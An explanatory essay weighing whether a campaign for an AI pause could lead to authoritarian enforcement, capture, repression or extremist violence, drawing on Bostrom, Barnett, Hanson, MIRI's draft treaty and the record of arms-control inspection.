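# Could a political movement against AI end in authoritarian or extremist rule, and how should that risk be weighed against a pause?

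## What a pause on AI means and how a campaign for one could go wrong

A pause on AI is a deliberate, temporary stop or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these "frontier" systems by training them on vast numbers of specialised chips. The term "compute" refers to these chips and their processing power. Supporters of a pause mainly fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and humans can no longer correct them. They fear this most from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would exceed human cognitive abilities and that some campaigners think could kill everyone.

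Most of the argument about a pause concerns whether it would make AI safer, but people who take the technical danger seriously also worry about the political risks. A government that bans a technology has to police the ban. A movement strong enough to win such a ban may turn violent or be taken over by people with other aims, and a pause that voters accepted for a year may still be in force after thirty. How serious these dangers are depends a good deal on the kind of pause.

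### The kinds of pause

A short pause has a planned end. In 2023 thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asking AI companies to pause for six months. Scott Alexander summarised a debate on the subject later that year in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, and noted that its organisers could not find any participant to defend that request. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the six months, and companies would then make up the missed progress in one jump. Some participants preferred to wait until just before AI became dangerous and then pause for about as long as the leading developer's lead over its rivals allowed. Others wanted a pause to last until governments had set up an agency to vet new systems.

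The short pause under discussion in late 2026 is a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, but said this did not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A deliberate, temporary slowdown is still a pause in the broad sense, though much milder than what most campaigners have in mind.

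An indefinite pause is a halt with no end date, whether or not its advocates call it a ban. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher in November 2026 asking for an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. Nobody has agreed on a test for "safely", so a halt on those terms could last two years or a century. The Future of Life Institute's later call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, also sets conditions, not a date, for lifting the ban.

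A treaty ban is a ban that states agree on among themselves. On 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand that the United States and China negotiate a treaty ban on superintelligence. Their presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen days later. One demonstrator argued that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does, according to *Stop The AI Race* on the Greek news site Enikos. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, had proposed a draft agreement along the lines of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

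A data-centre moratorium is a local, state or national halt to building the server complexes where companies train and run AI. Howell Township in Michigan, with around 8,000 inhabitants, adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Neither measure itself pauses AI research. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that a developer who gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles north, and that some construction may move abroad.

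The biggest political difference between these halts is how they end. A six-month moratorium expires unless someone renews it. A halt that lasts until AI is safe, or until Congress has passed a comprehensive law, ends only when someone in authority decides that the condition has been met, and whoever makes that decision has a lot of power over the technology.

### Who wants what in late 2026

PauseAI is a network of volunteers with national chapters. Its British group organised the London march of November 2026, which drew hundreds of people. The group called for tighter regulation and a pause in developing advanced AI. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 300 people at an earlier march in February asked the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause.

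Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go much further. They propose that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty of unlimited duration. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

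More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked for much less in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which they signed in July 2026. They want Washington to help build the means of slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. By one early count, the signatories made up about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory. They also disagree among themselves, as shown by the statements that the blogger thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI employee promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever", while a colleague thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Soares found the text too soft and asked what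 good "security measures" would do against machines that improve themselves.

In September the heads of the AI laboratories called for a slowdown. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that firms in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described company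 founders as increasingly championing a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres. But the founders have adopted the campaign's language much more than its demands, since Amodei wants to go on building AI and to keep advanced chips out of China while he does so.

Residents who oppose data centres usually do so for local reasons rather than because of AI. Over a hundred people spoke against the Howell project at a planning meeting, where almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water and others wanted to keep the area rural. The project's backers later withdrew it. Understanding AI considers the fear about water exaggerated, because factories and farms use far more, but takes the worry about electricity bills seriously. Across the United States, more than 25 data-centre projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, yet factories that make servers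 and electrical gear for data centres meet almost no resistance.

Some organisers are trying to bring these groups together. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October 2026, lists partners ranging from National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement to Stop the AI Race, whose founder warns of human extinction. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that they jointly called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for regulation by Congress, which leaves open what would end the freeze. Earlier attempts at an alliance went less smoothly. A programmer who joined the London march in February because he feared extinction complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left, and that he doubted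 the head of the largest American union federation could say clearly what AI policy he wanted. Groups worried about AI risk and the Sanders camp have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries.

"The movement against AI" is therefore a loose term for groups that want different things. A six-month building ban could satisfy a township without giving Soares what he wants, and the tools that the laboratory employees want would not lower anyone's electricity bill. Anyone who claims that the movement is dangerous has to specify which part of it and which demand they mean.

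### What would count as going wrong

An authoritarian government prevents its opponents from competing freely for power or removing the rulers. A totalitarian government also tries to control private life, belief and association. An agency that counts AI chips and answers to an elected parliament is neither authoritarian nor totalitarian. A government that used the same agency to shut down its rivals would be authoritarian, and one that searched private computers for forbidden research and punished people for their opinions on AI would be close to totalitarian.

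Extremism is support for violence, or for abolishing other people's basic rights, as a means to a political end. A drastic demand or tactic does not by itself make someone an extremist. In September 2025 two protesters spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office without violating anyone's rights. Marches, petitions and crowded planning meetings are ordinary democratic politics, whatever the merits of the arguments behind them.

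Capture occurs when a faction with other aims takes over a broad movement's leadership, demands or gains. Building a coalition openly is not capture. Sanders, for example, wants a construction ban partly as leverage for labour and child-safety laws, and anyone who joins him can see that.

### Bostrom's list and the four routes

Bostrom's working paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. His model of the best timing mostly favours reaching human-level AI quickly and then stopping briefly before its full release, so he does not oppose every pause. Much of the list is strategic or technical. For instance, a pause might come so early that people think it pointless and refuse a later one that they need, or work might move to less scrupulous countries. But several items are political, and with one addition they fall into four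 routes by which a campaign against AI could end in authoritarian or extremist politics: enforcement, radicalisation, capture and repression.

**Enforcement.** One risk Bostrom describes is that governments create a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, and "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction". The apparatus would last as long as the ban, which he fears could be permanent. A moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or officials could keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He compares the second case to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, with the people in charge thinking "not today" on each launch date. This could happen without anyone being inconsistent, because if those who decide are always healthy and not very old, each new cohort may have its own good reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition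 to end such delays in most cases, but not necessarily where one dominant power or an international body has wide discretion over timing. Alexander, in the *Astral Codex Ten* essay, thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", since global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. He was less sure that a pause would end on time, and noted that California had nearly banned house-building without a police state.

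**Radicalisation.** Agitation for a pause makes some people violent, and it polarises everyone else until legislatures can no longer pass careful safety laws. Bostrom also describes a slower version, in which a pause causes a recession, people lose hope in the future, and politics becomes a fight over a fixed stock of resources. A handful of attackers would be enough to show the first version, while the second would appear in elections. There is some evidence on both from 2025 and 2026.

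One of Bostrom's items describes the **capture** of a campaign, though he does not use the word. Lawmakers pass the pause that campaigners wanted but exempt national security, so AI work moves from civilian companies to the armed forces. There it attracts less public scrutiny and may lean towards destructive uses, and the risk of an AI-assisted coup grows. A politician or a company could take over a campaign in much the same way. Quarrels among the groups that oppose AI probably make this easier, because a coalition without an agreed aim has no obvious way to tell when someone has changed its direction.

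**Repression.** In this route, the authoritarians are the movement's opponents. The state responds to the movement with surveillance, prosecutions or bans on protest, perhaps pointing to the violence of a few, and keeps these powers after the original reason for them has passed. Bostrom's list does not include this route, and its nearest item is a backlash in which AI companies and officials unite and sideline safety researchers, who lose influence but not their liberty.

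Enforcing a pause can do harm only after some authority has adopted one. But a campaign alone can lead to radicalisation and repression, and may well produce more of both if it fails, so rejecting a pause would not remove those risks.

Bostrom also doesn't attach a probability to anything on his list. He calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", and lists a few possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research. He does say how the risks vary with the type of pause. The mildest case is a leading developer that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads in early 2026 were a few months at most. A moratorium by a single government raises the risk of militarisation and of a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office seizes further powers. He thinks such a moratorium is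 also more likely to outlast its purpose if it grows out of a mass mobilisation that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international ban with effective inspection could close the military loophole. But it would also leave nowhere for development to continue, which makes the ban more likely to become permanent, and its inspectors might eventually become the instrument of a global totalitarian system. With weak inspection, development would continue in secret programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate.

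## The view that a halt could not be enforced without tyranny

The fullest case that enforcing a pause leads to tyranny comes from Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote the essay for the debate that Alexander later summarised. He was unsure about the merits of a brief pause and argued only against halts with no fixed end date. He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose such a halt and hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

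1. The cost of training an AI system of a given ability falls every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve.
2. A country that breaks a halt could become enormously rich, so sooner or later some country will break it.
3. A halt therefore lasts only if somebody can enforce it everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to it.
4. As costs fall, the enforcers have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually the exchange of research ideas as well.
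5. A worldwide authority that watches people this closely for decades is a police state, or will turn into one.

If all five are true, a long halt either collapses or ends in tyranny. Barnett compared hold-out countries to tax havens, which survive most governments' opposition because a small country gains so much by being one. He expected the gains from AI to be far larger. He added that better training methods often come from small experiments and from papers that anyone can read online, so stopping this progress would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He acknowledged that his conclusion was uncertain, and he did not accuse campaigners of wanting a police state. He would even accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was.

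The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause for two reasons. She thought it unlikely that anyone could set up a global pause that did what its advocates wanted. If someone did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) that regulators' reach would have to keep growing. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. To keep the same control over AI of a given power, regulators would have to cover more firms and countries every year. They might start with specialised chips and data centres, but other hardware would soon be good enough. Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software, so an agency could end up supervising most computing. He thinks even rules limited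 to who may build the most powerful systems would soon require something like a world government.

### Where the argument comes from

Barnett drew on Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argued that if technology keeps developing, devastation at some point becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he meant a world in which states can rarely prevent crimes, nothing reliably makes every state cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always use a destructive technology.

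In one of Bostrom's examples, nuclear bombs are easy to make, and the police would have to stop everyone who wanted to build one. He imagined everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that stream constantly to monitoring stations, where officers can dispatch a drone or a police unit. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the paper, he did not claim that this would be desirable all things considered. He saw the hypothesis as one reason, which other reasons might outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and global government. By 2026 he was also worried about what such an apparatus might do, as his list of the harms of a pause shows.

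*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes two objections that also apply to AI. The first is that a global state with powers of total surveillance would be about as dangerous as the threats it was meant to prevent, because states have caused the closest things so far to the devastation that Bostrom feared. The Khmer Rouge, for instance, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. The second is that bans restrict people who would have behaved well anyway. A ban on a cheap new way of enriching uranium would stop General Electric or Hitachi from using it in power stations long before it stopped North Korea.

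In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He lowered the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall in that time, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. The estimates differ so much because elites in past totalitarian states could see that neighbouring countries were freer and richer, while a world government would have no neighbours for its elites to compare it with.

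Caplan admitted that these figures were guesses, but they can still illustrate how much the risk depends on whether a treaty leads to a world government. On his figures, an indefinite pause that made a single world government 2 percentage points more likely would add about half a percentage point to the risk of a thousand-year tyranny. But a treaty that leaves nearly two hundred states in place, with their own armies and a right to withdraw, does not reduce the number of countries. Anyone who wants to apply the 25 per cent to a pause first has to show how the treaty would merge the states that signed it into one.

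AI in 2026 also differs from Bostrom's easily made bomb, because training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips. Falling training costs could narrow that difference, so the amount of policing a halt needs depends on how fast those costs fall and how long the halt lasts.

### Can one hold-out break a halt?

The people who most want a halt agree with Barnett that it has to be global. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

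They are more hopeful than Barnett about bringing the others in, and the tax-haven comparison is weak in one respect, because a country can become a tax haven by passing a law, while an AI hold-out needs chips. Most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. While that remains true, a few governments can deny a hold-out most of what it needs without policing its citizens. The comparison becomes stronger as AI requires fewer chips, or once another country learns to make good ones.

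An episode from June 2026 supports both sides. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A democratic government halted a leading developer's best models with an administrative order. But Anthropic noted that the vulnerability that had alarmed officials could already be reproduced in rival systems, which the order did not cover.

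If a country refuses to stop, the draft treaty allows sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. Barnett had warned that a world government might have to go to war with countries that would not join. The possible use of force is a serious drawback of a halt, but it is not the same as tyranny. States can bomb a data centre abroad without abolishing elections at home, although governments have often used wars as an excuse to restrict freedom.

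### What the inspectors would inspect

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the fifteen articles of the draft treaty, which describes enforcement more specifically than critics often do. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report their code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. Above 10²⁴, all training would be illegal. By 2025, about thirty models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would therefore ban training GPT-4 again, though people could keep using existing AI.

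Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. One is as powerful as three to ten ordinary personal computers, so the limit leaves out households and most small businesses. Inspectors at the facilities would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do some of this work. The technical body would also monitor chip factories and approve sales.

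Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by comparing sales records, electricity use and whistleblower tips. A signatory could also request a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

These measures amount to strict industrial regulation and some spying on other states, which already happens. The rules on research reach further into people's lives. They would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread over many separate computers, and on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to build general-purpose AI. A government agency in each country would enforce them, partly by interviewing researchers. The draft explicitly permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. But a doctoral student who discovered how to train a language model with much less computation, and put the method online, could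 be committing a crime even if they had used no controlled chips.

Dangerous work is also hard to identify. Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI activity from forbidden activity. Inspectors who can't tell them apart are likely to ask to see more.

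The draft allows restrictions to tighten over time. The technical body could update the training thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and in an emergency its director could change the key ones for up to thirty days. MIRI includes this power because it expects better methods to make small training runs dangerous. Barnett and Hanson expect the same and conclude that regulation would never stop expanding. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course creates more. The text of 2025 and 2026 contains nothing like a freedom tag, although whether anyone could hold the enforcers to account is a separate question.

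### The record of weapons inspection

Much of the plan comes from arms control. Moving chips into a few declared sites is modeled on START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the short-notice visits are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The use of cameras and sensors follows the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs.

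None of these systems has required totalitarian rule. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants in Japan, Germany and Canada for decades, and all three are still democracies. Its inspectors count and seal material at known sites and have no reason to search homes. Chemical inspectors visit private factories that make products for ordinary customers, and these factories are more like commercial data centres.

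Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the nuclear treaty did not work very well. There were five recognised nuclear states when it was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Free Beacon credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. Syria likewise joined the chemical weapons convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards. These enforcement failures count against the idea that a treaty could prevent every breach of a halt, but they do not support the fear of tyranny. When inspection fell short, the other members tolerated the breach, imposed sanctions or, in a few cases, used force, but they did not set up a world police state.

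Two differences make the nuclear comparison less reassuring. First, the amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes, while a limit on AI training goes out of date within a few years. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the relevant uranium isotope in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon, and an inspector can use those figures for a whole career. Second, the world has lived with nine nuclear states, whereas MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence anywhere would probably be catastrophic. Someone who believes this cannot accept the nuclear treaty's failure rate and will be tempted to seek a lower one through more surveillance.

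Nuclear history offers a precedent for the research rules too. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which goes back to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The United States stayed a democracy under this rule but found it hard to apply. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after others published similar material. A democracy can censor a narrow field of science, but some of the information may well get out. AI research is much broader than bomb design, and far more people do it.

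### How fast an evader catches up

Suppose that the frontier is frozen and somebody keeps working in secret with a fraction of the leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *T* months, an evader with a share *s* of the leader's compute catches up after

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*s*) months.

An evader with a tenth of the required compute has to wait for the requirement to fall tenfold. That takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months at eight months each. With a hundredth of the compute, the wait is 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

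In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, published a central estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen. Barnett used an older estimate of nine months for systems that recognise images. Newer estimates tend to show faster progress. A sixfold gain a year would cut the wait for an evader with a tenth of the compute to about 15 months. Hanson's tenfold fall is faster still, though he gives a range of threefold to thirtyfold. He measures the cost of answering questions, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies run their models more efficiently, so his figure probably overstates the gain in training alone.

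| Rate of improvement | Evader with 10% of the leader's compute | Evader with 1% | Evader with 10%, to go well past the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 9 months (Barnett) | 30 months | 60 months | 90 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| Sixfold a year | 15 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| Tenfold a year (Hanson, all costs) | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
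| Thirtyfold a year (Hanson's upper end) | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The last column covers what happens after an evader catches up with the frozen frontier, which is what supporters of a halt mainly fear. Catching up is not in itself a disaster, because it only gives the evader the kind of system that others already had when the halt began. The column assumes that a dangerous system would need a hundred times the frontier's compute on the day of the freeze, but nobody knows the real figure. If it is lower, the danger comes sooner, and if the frontier is already dangerous when it freezes, the earlier columns are the relevant ones.

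The same calculation can test the treaty's limit of 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent efficiency, 16 of them would do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. They would pass the threshold for compulsory monitoring in less than three weeks, but would need about five years to reach the absolute ban. Suppose that the most advanced model at the time of the halt took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A year-long run on 16 chips, which the treaty does not require a laboratory to declare, could match that model after about eight years if the compute needed halves every eight months, or after a little under five years if it falls sixfold each year.

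Two recent models offer some direct evidence that the compute needed to train a capable model falls like this. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They class both as near-frontier models, though by these estimates each took at most about half the compute of GPT-4, which had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

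A halt also changes who benefits from gains in training efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how more efficient training lets more actors reach a given level of performance and raises the performance each can reach. Without a halt, the biggest companies use these gains to stay ahead, and will probably meet new dangers first. Under a halt, only those who evade the law keep advancing, because the companies that obey it have stopped.

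### Why a halt might slow the evaders too

The calculations in the table assume that methods keep improving at the old speed after most of the industry has stopped, but they might not. Researchers test new methods by running experiments. The big companies run most of the large ones, and the treaty would end those experiments. Researchers who now publish or leak their results would have to change subject or break the law. An evader could still run small experiments, but a method that works on a small model does not always work on a large one.

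In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that investment has driven most of AI's recent progress and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Wolajacy concludes that we should never pause, because the momentum might not come back. But the same claim weakens the case that enforcement needs a police state. If a halt causes a long slump in AI, fewer people will try to evade it, and they will have fewer resources.

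If a halt only doubled the halving time to 16 months, an evader with a tenth of the frontier's compute would need 53 months to catch up, and one with a hundredth would need almost nine years. Research rules could therefore gain substantial time without working perfectly.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Barnett thought most progress in methods came from small-scale work, and a secret state programme would not depend on private investors. The treaty leaves existing AI systems in use, and these could help an evader with research. Chips would get cheaper unless the controls on chip research held. Barnett estimated that even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Nobody has observed a worldwide halt in AI research, so any figure for the slowdown is a guess. Scher and colleagues (2026) still warned in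 the July 2026 version of their paper that advances in AI or in ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective.

### Would states give up the pause first?

In a comment on Barnett's essay, a reader called Zach objected that people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than live under totalitarian rule. Zach found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to Bostrom's surveillance collars. On this view, even if Barnett is right that a permanent halt would require tyranny, pushing for a pause hardly makes tyranny more likely, because the pause will end first.

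Barnett replied that totalitarian government is not a remote possibility, since about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because none of those countries became an autocracy to enforce a ban on a technology. Hanson's evidence supports Zach here. He notes that the world has so far given global regulators only weak powers, such as scolding and nudging. If governments have always refused to give an international body real power over them, a poorly enforced treaty is more likely than a world police force. Alexander expected the same of global treaties in general.

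Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, thinks a halted AI programme is unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about something so useful (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). If she is right, the pressure to resume will grow as the benefits become more obvious, making it harder to expand the police powers.

Zach's reply gives a reason to think tyranny is less likely, but it does not defend a permanent halt, because it assumes that the halt will fail. It is also strongest where voters can end the pause. Governments could extend their powers in small steps, none of which looks like a choice between AI and freedom, and citizens of an autocracy would have no say.

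### Pauses of one, five and thirty years

A one-year pause would not need anything close to a police state. Governments could enforce it by watching chip sales and large data centres while leaving research alone. An evader with a tenth of the leader's compute would not even reach the old frontier within the year unless costs fell at Hanson's tenfold rate or faster.

A five-year halt would be harder to enforce. If methods kept improving as fast as they did before the halt, even an evader with a hundredth of the compute would reach the frozen frontier within that time, at every rate in the table. Governments would have to lower the hardware limits at least once and would probably want the research rules as well. Experience with weapons inspection suggests that democracies can tolerate the hardware limits. The research rules threaten freedom more, and how much more depends largely on who can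 check the people enforcing them.

Barnett's argument is strong for a halt lasting thirty years. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability halved only every 16 months, it would fall about six-millionfold, and a single H100 could then train the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP frontier model in about five days. The compute needed may well stop falling long before that. If it doesn't, governments would have to police individual computers or let the halt lapse, and a lapse is more likely given the weak record of global regulators.

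## The view that a mass campaign against AI breeds extremism

A campaign against AI could do political harm even if it never got a law passed. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues that people worried about AI safety would lose control of any popular movement they built. Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), thinks mass opposition is coming whether or not anyone organizes it, and expects it to turn nastier. Leicht mainly fears bad policy and Sun mainly fears unrest. Neither predicts a dictatorship, so their arguments alone don't show that a campaign would lead to extremist rule.

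Most of those steps could occur in any mass movement. AI adds the claim that everyone may soon die, a handful of famous executives to blame, demands that go out of date within a year or two, and a technology that would be very useful to whoever took over the movement.

### Why the movement might drift

Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge the movement by its progress on that demand. If the leaders change the demand, members feel betrayed and the movement splits. But useful demands on AI safety keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Members also can't see whether they are reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects such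 a movement to drift towards ideas with more popular appeal, such as hostility to big companies.

Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He argues that its supporters did not move on to another issue together, and cites the anti-EU party UKIP's poor showing after the 2016 referendum. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later rebuilt much of the same following around migration and the complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. A populist movement can apparently survive a change of demands if it keeps its leader and its enemy, so capture is a more serious worry than Leicht's example suggests.

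Such a movement could draw on what Sun calls AI populism, the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" and that billionaires are pushing it onto an unwilling public. People who hold this view care little whether ChatGPT is useful. Most of them know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what these companies build, so they use whatever leverage they can find, such as blocking a local data centre. Sun cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people resist technologies that replace their work, like the power loom, and accept those that make new work possible, like the telescope. If he is right, hostility to AI will grow as people lose jobs to it, whatever campaigners do.

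### Turning opponents into enemies

Campaigns often work by making an activity shameful. At the National Conservatism conference (NatCon) in Washington in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a fight against AI developers "as betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". The quotation is from a report by The Verge, excerpted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*.

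Miller has argued that stigma could slow AI more than laws would. If the public came to see AI research as evil, graduates would avoid the field, investors and suppliers would pull out, and people would voluntarily report secret projects. This would solve part of the enforcement problem, because neighbours and colleagues would do some of the watching that Barnett expected of a police state. But it is not obviously better for freedom, because neighbours would also watch people who had broken no law, and anyone they ostracised could not appeal to a court.

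Shunning someone is not in itself extremism, but it may lead to it. Campaigners can bargain with researchers they consider merely wrong, but if they see them as traitors, the usual punishment for treason is prison or worse. Miller rejects violence as self-defeating. He has written that the backlash needs enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that researchers get hurt. Nobody knows how to control stigma that precisely, especially in a movement with no membership list.

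Still, campaigners have stigmatised whole trades before. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. That campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery. People who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have less time.

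### Does a threat of extinction justify anything?

Suppose someone thinks burning down a laboratory would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that equals 8,000 lives saved on average, far more than the fire would probably kill. Few other political grievances could lead someone to expect an act of violence to save so many lives.

The same number is also a reason not to attack if the attack would backfire. Someone who saw a 10 per cent chance that the fire would lower the risk by one in a million, and a 90 per cent chance that it would raise the risk by as much, would expect it to cause 6,400 more deaths. Campaigners have good reasons to expect it to backfire. Violence discredits them and gives governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It also encourages officials to treat AI as a security matter, which would make it harder to achieve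 public oversight and a treaty.

Most people in the movement accept this, but a single person who doesn't can do a lot of damage. Among many thousands who believe that extinction is near, those who resort to violence will tend to be the ones most mistaken about what it achieves. A plain rule against attacking people is safer, because it doesn't depend on each person correctly judging the consequences of an attack.

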